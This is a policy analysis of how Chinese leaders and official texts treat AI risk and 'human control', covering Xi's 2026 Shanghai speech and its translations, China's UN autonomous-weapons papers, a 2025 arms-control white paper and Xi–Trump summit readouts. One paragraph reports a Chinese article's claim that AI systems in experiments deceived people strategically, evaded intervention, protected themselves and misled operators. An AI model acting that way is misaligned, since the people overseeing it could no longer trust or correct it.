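Two days later Xi spoke at WAIC in person for the first time. The presidents or prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended, as did the UN secretary-general and official delegates from many other countries.

Xi began with questions for humanity. The first is "How to get along with thinking machines?" in the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026). Sinocism's more literal translation has "when machines begin to think", which makes thinking machines a future and less certain development. His other questions were about ethics, the gap between rich and poor countries, and security when algorithms help make decisions.

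He then made four points. In the first, on innovation, he urged countries to encourage open source and sharing. The second contained the main passage on risk. Xi said AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and countries should take its "inherent and secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险) seriously. He said they should set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and that they should prevent misuse and ensure that AI is always under human control (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下).

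In the same point, Xi turned to trade and technology restrictions. He said countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. He named nobody, but American export controls are the obvious target. Quoting only the sentence on human control, as MIRI's memo nearly does, leaves out the complaint Xi attached to it.

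His third point was about protecting cultural diversity. His fourth was about global governance, in which he wanted an important role for the UN and help for poorer countries. He also announced 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries and celebrated the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. He did not call for self-reliance, which had been one of his main demands in Beijing. Premier Li Qiang had also left it out at WAIC in 2025.

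The reference to loss of control came near the end, in one clause of a sentence about how fast AI was advancing. The official English text and the bilingual version on a Yunnan provincial government website both translate it as "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese sentence uses the construction 越是……越要 ("the more … the more") and literally means that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control (防范失控的措施越要及时完善). The English mentions the speed and the measures but omits the proportional link between them.

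Another change in translation works in the opposite direction. Xi said in Chinese that China had always given equal weight to development and *anquan* (发展和安全并重). In the official English, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". This replaces a familiar formula for balancing growth against risk with a statement about caution, so foreign readers could easily overestimate how much China prioritizes safety. It is a clearer case than most of the translations discussed so far of a foreign-facing version that puts more emphasis on safety, though the difference is only one sentence.

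The guests on the platform mostly represented countries with no frontier AI companies. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), they acknowledged that AI posed "potential risks" and said that all countries should share the technology. They had come for access, so Xi's promises of training and open models suited them better than his warning about losing control. The warning is hard to explain if the speech was only a performance for the people in the hall. Xi may also have had American officials and foreign scientists in mind, particularly since the Chinese and American governments were preparing for talks.

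### How the speech reached Chinese readers

Xinhua released the Chinese text on the day of the speech, and the Overseas Edition of *People's Daily* printed it in full on page 2 the next morning. That edition is mainly for Chinese speakers abroad, so it is weak evidence of what officials in China read. Better evidence comes from the speech's later use in a state television programme, features in domestic newspapers and a study article on the theory page of *People's Daily*. The speech is a dual-audience text because Xi prepared it for foreign guests and the official media then presented it to Chinese readers as something to learn from.

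The speech's publication in China gives the warning some extra weight, because it would be hard for Xi to treat loss of control as a story meant only for foreigners once Chinese officials had been told to study the speech. But the editors may have cared more about his standing as a host than about the warning. The Overseas Edition printed the speech on the same page as reports of his meetings with the Thai and Cambodian prime ministers and the UN secretary-general.

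The shorter versions dropped the reference to loss of control:

| Text | "Under human control" | "Loss of control" |
|---|---|---|
| Full speech, Chinese and English | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign Ministry's English summary | Yes | No |
| News summary in the Overseas Edition | Yes | No |
| Chair's Statement from the conference | Yes | No |
| Article by Xue Lan and Chen Ying, in English | Yes | No |

The Foreign Ministry and the Overseas Edition cut nearly the whole closing passage, so they probably weren't targeting one sensitive phrase. But the pattern shows that "under human control" had become the agreed formula, which officials can repeat safely because diplomats have used it since the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. "Loss of control" was new for Xi when speaking specifically about AI, and few others repeated it at first.

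The Chair's Statement, issued in the conference's name, is more concrete than Xi's speech in some respects. The seventh of its 15 points repeats his remedies and the words on human control. In the eighth, the statement warns that more advanced AI could threaten finance, electricity, communications and transport, and asks the world's leading AI companies to develop it prudently and add the necessary guardrails. The ninth point is that AI agents need clear limits on what they may decide and do. The eighth point was presumably meant partly for American companies, although its wording applies equally to Chinese ones.

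Articles in the official press mostly stressed opportunity and fairness. On July 14, before the conference, a page 3 commentary in *People's Daily* under another pen name, Huan Yu Ping (2026), called for openness and an end to "zero-sum" thinking so that every country could benefit from AI. After the conference, a front-page feature in the paper's Overseas Edition (People's Daily, 2026) described how modern China had missed the waves of technological revolution and been beaten for its backwardness.

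A feature by Xinhua (2026), in a newspaper on the National Bureau of Statistics' website, opens with Xi's call for human wisdom and international consensus to guide AI, the sentence immediately after his clause on loss of control. The feature's first subheading describes AI as a new engine of world economic growth. The state television programme *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (CCTV News, 2026) takes its title from another of Xi's hopeful phrases. *Steering AI Toward Good and Strengthening the Foundations of Global Governance* (Huang, 2026), a report on one of the conference's forums, opens with his question about thinking machines.

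The article of August 20 discusses the danger in more detail than Xi did. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua dean, wrote it with Chen Ying, who works at a centre for the study of Xi Jinping Thought. *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (Xue and Chen, 2026) quotes Xi's passage on risks and human control in full, then warns that the results could be severe and unpredictable if a system's goals depart from what people intended and nobody steps in. It reports that AI systems in experiments have deceived people strategically, evaded intervention, protected themselves and misled their operators. Most of this happened in simulations, it adds, but the potential risks "cannot be ignored".

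Xue and Chen's commentary on Xi's words gave *People's Daily* readers a fairly precise account of what "human control" might mean, close to what AI safety researchers abroad would say. But this account is one paragraph in an article about what China offers other countries. The rest covers WAICO, training for developing countries, and China's open-source models, which Xue and Chen say people have downloaded more than 10 billion times. They also accuse "certain countries" of using AI governance to protect their own technological lead. Chen's job makes the article somewhat official, but it is a signed piece on page 9 and has much less authority than the speech it explains.

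### What the analysts made of it

*Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, describes an escalation in the July 8 speech, with Xi's tone moving from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". The Chinese partly supports this, because 日益显现 ("increasingly apparent") describes something people can already see. But "is going wrong" is too strong, because Xi's metaphor of a double-edged sword covers benefits as well as harms, he applied it to AI "and other frontier technologies", and he didn't name any harm that had already happened.

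Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at Trivium China, interpreted the Shanghai speech in both DigiChina's forum and her firm's *Regulating open source* (2026), so the two pieces count as one opinion. She thinks Xi intends to compete hard in AI but values stability more than quick gains. She expects more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. But she sees no sign that Beijing is ready to abandon open source, because free Chinese models could make much of the world dependent on Chinese technology.

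Xi plainly endorsed open source in his first point. The Chair's Statement is more qualified, encouraging open source "in a responsible manner" (以负责任的方式) and respecting companies' own choices, so regulators or companies could hold back a powerful model without contradicting it. The July 8 speech in Beijing is better evidence of stricter rules than the Shanghai speech, in which Xi was mainly recommending laws to other countries. In Beijing he told a hall containing senior Chinese officials to improve their own laws. He did not name a ministry or set a deadline in either speech.

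Schaefer also writes in the Trivium piece that the Shanghai speech raised questions about "existential" AI risk. Xi asked how people could get along with thinking machines, but he never mentioned extinction, human survival or catastrophe, so Schaefer's claim depends on a generous interpretation of that question.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group writes in the DigiChina forum that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it briefly among other topics. She argues that its prominence at WAIC and its fuller treatment on July 8 suggest a "subtle but meaningful" shift, but leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

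The order of points within the speeches gives some support to the less flattering possibility. Risk came last of five points in January and last of six on July 8, both times before Chinese audiences, but second of four in the speech to foreigners. The difference in topic may explain this, since risk naturally takes up more of a speech about AI than of one about all of science. The January text also counts against pure opportunism, because Xi talked about technology getting out of control in a closed meeting, and the public did not learn of his remarks for four months. A leader who only wanted credit abroad would have had no reason to raise the subject there.

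Rebecca Arcesati's reading fits the wording best. She regards the explicit mention of loss of control as new and important, but finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment. The monitoring and emergency response Xi proposed could apply to a model that evades its operators, but also to a cyberattack or a flood of fake videos. He didn't call for ways to shut systems down or for tests of deception, which would have been much clearer signs of concern about alignment.

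Arcesati sees one possible clue in Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, because "inherent" could refer to flaws in a model's design. TC260's framework makes this clue harder to use, since it puts AI escaping human control in the 衍生 class, which Xi's translators call "secondary". A Chinese official could therefore take "inherent" risks to mean unreliable models or contaminated data, and count loss of control as a "secondary" risk.

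She also suggests that the Party may be moving toward a broader idea of human control that includes people's judgment and power. Her evidence is an essay, apparently Wen Ping's, that the Party's top theory journal published shortly before the speech. Xi's phrase "trusted tool" is close to Wen's title, but a later *People's Daily* article about deceptive machines used the same phrase. The official wording is loose enough to cover both Wen's broader concern and machine deception, and Xi did not choose between them.

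Reports of new limits on Chinese open-source models are just as ambiguous. Arcesati can't tell whether officials are worried about unsafe models or about losing valuable technology to foreigners. Trivium reported in late July that regulators were consulting AI and chip companies about tighter export controls on advanced technology. The commerce ministry was leading the talks, which suggests that officials are more worried about losing technology.

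## Human control of weapons in UN papers, summit accounts and PLA Daily

Xi said in Shanghai that AI must always be under human control, which could apply to a chatbot, a power grid or a missile. China's papers for the United Nations talks on weapons are more specific, because other governments want to know which weapons Beijing would give up. So far, Beijing seems willing to give up almost no weapons that anyone has built.

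### Five conditions for an "unacceptable" weapon

Since 2014, governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human help, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On April 13, 2018, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the delegation stressed that the ban would cover only their use. Countries could still have developed and built them. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a competition for fully autonomous drone swarms.

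A position paper that China had released a few days earlier did not support a ban at all, as Lawfare, which carried the same analysis, points out. It did define the weapons, very narrowly. China used nearly the same definition four years later in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), this time to describe "unacceptable" weapons. The definition has five conditions:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
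2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China proposed that governments work toward a treaty prohibiting weapons that meet all five conditions. Requiring all five would exclude many weapons from the ban, as a few examples show.

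| Weapon | Lethal | No human control during the task | Cannot be stopped | Indiscriminate | Learns beyond expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple anti-personnel mine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Missile that finds radars by itself after launch | Yes | Yes | Some models | No | No |
| Ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles | Yes | In automatic mode | No | No | No |
| Imaginary learning swarm with an abort command | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly | Yes |
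| The same swarm without an abort command, attacking only tanks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The treaty would not ban any of these weapons. Among the real ones, the landmine comes closest to being banned, and it contains no AI. The tank-hunting swarm would fall outside the ban even though nobody could stop it and it had learned to do things its makers did not foresee.

A weapon that met all five conditions would also be of little use to a commander, because it might attack his own troops and he could not stop it. China would therefore lose almost nothing by giving it up, so the proposal is weak evidence of concern. China suggested following the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which forbids using and transferring them but not developing them.

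*China's position on autonomous weapons* describes the 2018 definition as "somewhat narrow". But the 2022 paper also sets a standard for "acceptable" weapons. These may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. The tank-hunting swarm fails this test, so it would be neither acceptable nor clearly banned. China does not say what should happen to such weapons. Each country would decide on its own safeguards for acceptable weapons.

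The autonomy condition is also ambiguous about whether launching a missile counts as human intervention. The phrase "once started" in the next condition suggests that it doesn't, but a government defending its own missile could argue that it does.

China also made a military case for autonomy in the same paper. It said the main purpose of autonomy was "to reduce the dependence on human and external resources in military operations" and help weapons survive on the battlefield. It warned that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence. Foreign diplomats who read the whole paper were unlikely to have concluded that China wanted to slow down military AI.

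Still, the third and fifth conditions together come close to what AI safety researchers mean by loss of control. China described such a weapon to foreigners in 2018, three years before the science ministry's committee wrote human control into its ethical norms. In 2023 the domestic texts on AI risk came before the foreign ones, but on weapons the foreign text apparently came first.

### What China kept and dropped after 2022

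The foreign ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) is the fullest statement of China's position on military AI as a whole. The ministry warned that military AI could cause "serious harms or even disasters" to mankind. It said that weapons must be under human control, that efforts must be made to ensure people can suspend them at any time, and that countries should avoid the premature use of technologies that could have serious consequences. It asked major countries not to seek "absolute military advantage". The paper ends with a common Chinese government complaint about countries that overstretch the idea of national security and put up barriers to technology.

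Beijing described its position paper on military AI in much the same terms to Chinese readers as to foreigners. *People's Daily* called it China's first proposal on regulating military AI and an important effort to lead international security governance, according to *China Presents Its Position Paper on Application of AI in the Military*, from the Indian research centre CCAS. China Daily's *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021) used almost identical language in English. Both newspapers presented the paper partly as an achievement of Chinese diplomacy, so the *People's Daily* coverage doesn't show that officers were meant to change anything.

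The later documents are less specific about stopping a weapon.

| Document | Weapons under human control | People can suspend them | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position paper, 2021 | Yes | Efforts to ensure it "at any time" | Not mentioned |
| Working paper, 2022 | Required of acceptable weapons | Required of acceptable weapons | For weapons that meet all five conditions |
| Submission to the UN, April 2025 | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
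| Paper to the weapons convention, November 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| White paper, November 2025, section on military AI | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The foreign ministry's April 2025 submission, published in English as *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*, answered a request from the UN General Assembly. The ministry again rejected "absolute military advantage" and proposed a system for testing military AI according to its level of risk. But it let the details depend on each country's conditions and said that safeguards should not hinder innovation. The Chinese text is very close to the English on the main points. It asks countries to ensure that people control the relevant weapons (确保由人控制相关武器系统), so there is no sign of a stronger promise to either audience.

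China's *Working paper* (2025) for the weapons convention is mostly about landmines. In its one paragraph on military AI, China asks for respect for international law and fewer civilian casualties, and calls the convention the best place to discuss autonomous weapons. The paper doesn't mention human control.

This doesn't prove that China has abandoned the earlier position. The 2025 papers cover the subject more briefly, and both refer to the 2021 position paper. In September 2025 Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu also told the UN Security Council that AI must be under human control at all times, as Zhang Jun had in 2023. *AI Safety in China #23* reports that Ma asked major powers to prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. However, if China strongly wanted a ban, it would probably have mentioned one in a paper to the convention that could adopt it.

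"Human control" has no agreed meaning at these talks. In a Chinese-language report for Tsinghua University, Zhu, Qiao and Su (2023) describe a lasting dispute over how people should control the use of force and how much control is necessary. The two main camps they identify are a group of developed countries represented by the United States and a coalition of 13 developing countries. Countries in both camps can support human control without agreeing on, for example, whether a person has to approve each target.

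### The white paper of November 2025

On November 27, 2025, the State Council's information office published China's first white paper on arms control in 20 years, in Chinese and English. It is the most authoritative of these documents because it states the position of the central government as a whole, including the armed forces. It is also meant for both domestic and foreign audiences. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, notes that Chinese white papers always serve to send a message, often to an international audience, and that Chinese state media covered this one at some length.

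According to the section on military AI in the English text on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", but "advances its military intelligence" in line with global military trends. "Military intelligence" here evidently means equipping the armed forces with AI, not spying. The two statements are compatible if an arms race means seeking superiority and China is only keeping up, though every participant in an arms race can say it is only keeping up.

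The government says that people must bear ultimate responsibility and that weapons must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". Mokry quotes the Chinese wording as 始终处在人类控制之下, "under human control at all times". The English version omits "at all times", so foreign readers got a slightly weaker statement.

The white paper connects human control only to preventing unauthorized actions. It covers harm to civilians separately, by requiring compliance with international humanitarian law. A humanitarian lawyer would worry mainly about a weapon that kills civilians, whether or not anyone had authorized the attack. Commanders also have to worry about a weapon that fires without orders, even if it hits a legitimate target.

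The government also says that "human beings rather than weapons should be the decisive element" in war. Mao Zedong wrote much the same in 1938, when the Party's forces had plenty of people and few good weapons. Chinese officers would recognise the statement as old doctrine, though it could pass for a principle of AI ethics.

Chinese coverage put much of its emphasis on other topics. The Chinese-language *Global Times* report by Guo and Yu, *全面阐释政策实践,展现中方坚定决心,中国时隔20年再发军控白皮书*, mentions AI near the top as one of several emerging fields, but its first subheading is China's promise not to enter a nuclear arms race with anyone. According to Mokry, Chinese commentators linked the new technologies to recent wars, citing drones, unmanned vessels and commercial satellites. They also criticized the United States more harshly than the white paper did. Tianjiao Jiang, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms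 Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, sees growing concern in Beijing about "cross-domain entanglement", in which new technologies blur the lines between kinds of warfare.

Mokry expects China to be more active in negotiations while avoiding limits on its own behaviour. The section on military AI fits that forecast, since it calls for an international framework but names no weapon that China would forgo and no practice that it would let others inspect.

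### From Lima to Shenzhen

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Governments choose what to include in their written summaries of leaders' meetings, and both included this affirmation, which is the best evidence that both accepted it.

*Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) treats command and control, force structure and decision-making as separate subjects, and the leaders' commitment covers only the last. A leader with ten minutes to respond could still order a launch because AI early-warning software wrongly reported an incoming attack. That would meet the commitment, since a human made the decision. The commitment still has some value because it rules out a system that launches by itself, and either government could quote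 it if the other seemed to be building one.

In September 2026 Xi met President Trump at the White House. Xinhua's Chinese readout quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should jointly prevent the misuse of AI and maintain human control (管控) over it. Xinhua's English list of results, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It separately reports that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, so at least on paper, the governments kept AI and military crises apart. The PLA's English-language website carried Xinhua's list a minute later, giving foreign readers the same diplomatic account.

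The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), has one sentence on AI from Xi, at the end of a long paragraph, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, illegal immigration and telephone fraud. He said that the countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI *anquan* risks, and ensure that AI is always under human control. The last clause repeats his Shanghai wording exactly. The readout doesn't mention weapons or military decisions in connection with AI.

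Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different account on American television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) No written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

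| Meeting | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same, in writing |
| Washington, September 2026 | Human control of AI technology; dialogue and incident channel | AI safety channel; agreement on the term "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI always under human control; no mention of military decisions | Humans involved in military decisions, according to Bessent |

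Bessent also described the agreement in more than one way. In the first version, humans are involved in "any" military decision that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should be launched without human involvement. Under the narrower version, a president could approve an operation and leave thousands of targeting decisions to software, which the first version would not allow.

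Even the broader version might not require much human control. An officer who had to approve 1,440 targets suggested by an AI system during a 12-hour shift would have 30 seconds for each, with no breaks. The officer would be involved in every decision but probably couldn't check many of them.

The Chinese readout could have omitted the agreement for several reasons. Xi may have used his general formula, and the Americans may have taken it to include weapons. The leaders may have discussed military decisions without agreeing on wording to publish. Or Xinhua may have left the subject out, as it did with Xi's warning about technology getting out of control in its summary of the January Politburo session. The Lima statement makes the first two explanations more likely, because it shows that Beijing will publish a commitment on AI and weapons once it has accepted the wording.

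However, this silence is not a denial, because Chinese outlets published Xinhua's text before Bessent spoke. *Science and Technology Daily*, a Chinese government newspaper, posted it at 4:20 p.m. on the day of the meeting, and the CAC's website posted it less than half an hour later. The two versions are identical, since Chinese outlets rarely depart from Xinhua's wording when they report on Xi.

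Each government chooses words that protect its own version of events. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's September statement that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In Xinhua's Shenzhen readout, only Trump uses the term (超级智能), while Xi continues to say "artificial intelligence". If Beijing did not adopt even the agreed name for the technology, American descriptions of other oral agreements deserve some caution.

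Trump made a broader claim than Bessent. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, quotes him in Chinese as saying that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together. Neither he nor Bessent described any rules. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work, but the article's headline presents the agreement as fact. The Reuters headline attributes it to Bessent. Someone who collected only headlines could mistake one American official's remark for a Chinese commitment.

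### Why the armed forces would want people in command

The most authoritative domestic text on military AI is Xi's 2022 report to the Party Congress, which calls for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities (加快无人智能作战力量发展). This instruction to the armed forces outranks anything in PLA Daily. It doesn't contradict the UN papers on human control, since an army can buy drones quickly and still require an officer to order each attack. It is harder to reconcile with the foreign ministry's advice to avoid premature use, because people under orders to hurry will tend to judge that a system is ready.

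PLA Daily regularly publishes articles on how to fight "intelligentized" wars, but it also prints warnings. A July 2025 article on humanoid robots in combat warned that faulty robots could kill indiscriminately or by accident, which would bring legal charges and moral condemnation. It called for research on the ethics and law of using them. The article was addressed to Chinese officers, so its warning is hard to dismiss as a performance for foreigners. But it is only a signed article, and one article can't show how often the newspaper prints such warnings.

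Military specialists also have practical doubts. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). In these articles, Chinese defence experts described technical obstacles, including problems with data, networks and testing, that could keep China from getting the full benefit of military AI. The review predates the boom that followed DeepSeek's R1 model, and some of the obstacles may since have shrunk. The experts mostly objected that the technology did not work well enough yet, and someone with that view may well want a human in charge for now and more autonomy later.

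Some in the security establishment also fear escalation. Li Yan directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. In an interview that *AI Safety in China #23* summarises, Li warned that people could lose control of advanced self-learning systems. Li also warned that uncertainty about technology could lead great powers to misjudge each other, and that their confrontation could become uncontrollable without good crisis management. Much of the interview attacks American policy, including what Li described as the use of AI for "cognitive warfare". This makes the warning more credible in one respect, because Li wasn't trying to sound agreeable to Americans.

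The Communist Party also has its own reason to want human command. The PLA is the Party's army, and the Party insists on "absolute leadership" over it. A weapon that chose its own targets would be a problem for any general, but a force that could act without orders would also threaten the principle on which the Party's rule depends. The white paper's phrase about preventing unauthorized actions is consistent with this concern, although the government doesn't say that it had the Party's authority in mind.

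The diplomatic and military texts therefore seem to share a wish for human command, for partly different reasons. The reasons matter because they would lead to different policies as the technology improves:

| Main reason for human control | What would probably happen as AI becomes more reliable |
|---|---|
| The systems make too many mistakes | Officers hand over more decisions |
| The Party must control its army | Leaders keep control of wars and major operations, but may delegate individual targets |
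| Machines should not decide to kill people | Humans keep approving individual attacks |

The first two reasons are easier to find in the domestic material than the third, though the article on humanoid robots does raise moral objections. If the first two are the main reasons, China could honestly accept the narrower version of Bessent's agreement and reject the broader one. A promise that people will decide on major operations would suit the Party, but one covering every military decision would limit the drone swarms its air force has been interested in since at least 2018.

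Chinese leaders' motives may matter less for catastrophic risk than what they do. A rule that only people can start a nuclear war would reduce the danger whether they accepted it out of concern for humanity or because they don't trust software with their own survival. Self-interest might make the rule last longer, at least until the leaders come to trust the software.

### PLA sources in reports on cooperation

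Engagement-oriented reports seldom use military sources. None of the 18 footnotes in MIRI's July memo cites a PLA publication, and the three Carnegie papers don't discuss one. Concordia AI covers military AI when diplomats or the central government raise it. *AI Safety in China #24* summarises the white paper's promises on human control and avoiding an arms race, and the previous issue summarises Ma's speech to the Security Council. Neither issue cites a text from the armed forces.

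This is a reasonable choice for organisations that study civilian AI safety, and military publications are often hard to obtain and interpret. But it means that on weapons, unlike on technical standards, their readers get mainly what Beijing has chosen to tell foreigners. They learn that China wants human control, but not that the Party Congress told the armed forces to speed up or that Chinese military experts have their own doubts about the technology.

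Without the missing sources, cooperation could look easier or harder than it is. American negotiators who read the Party Congress report would have reason not to expect China to give up autonomous weapons. The experts' doubts about unreliable systems would give them a specific topic to discuss, such as how each side tests a weapon before trusting it. The officers who would have to answer such questions take part in the military talks on crisis communication, which were separate from the dialogue on AI in the September list.
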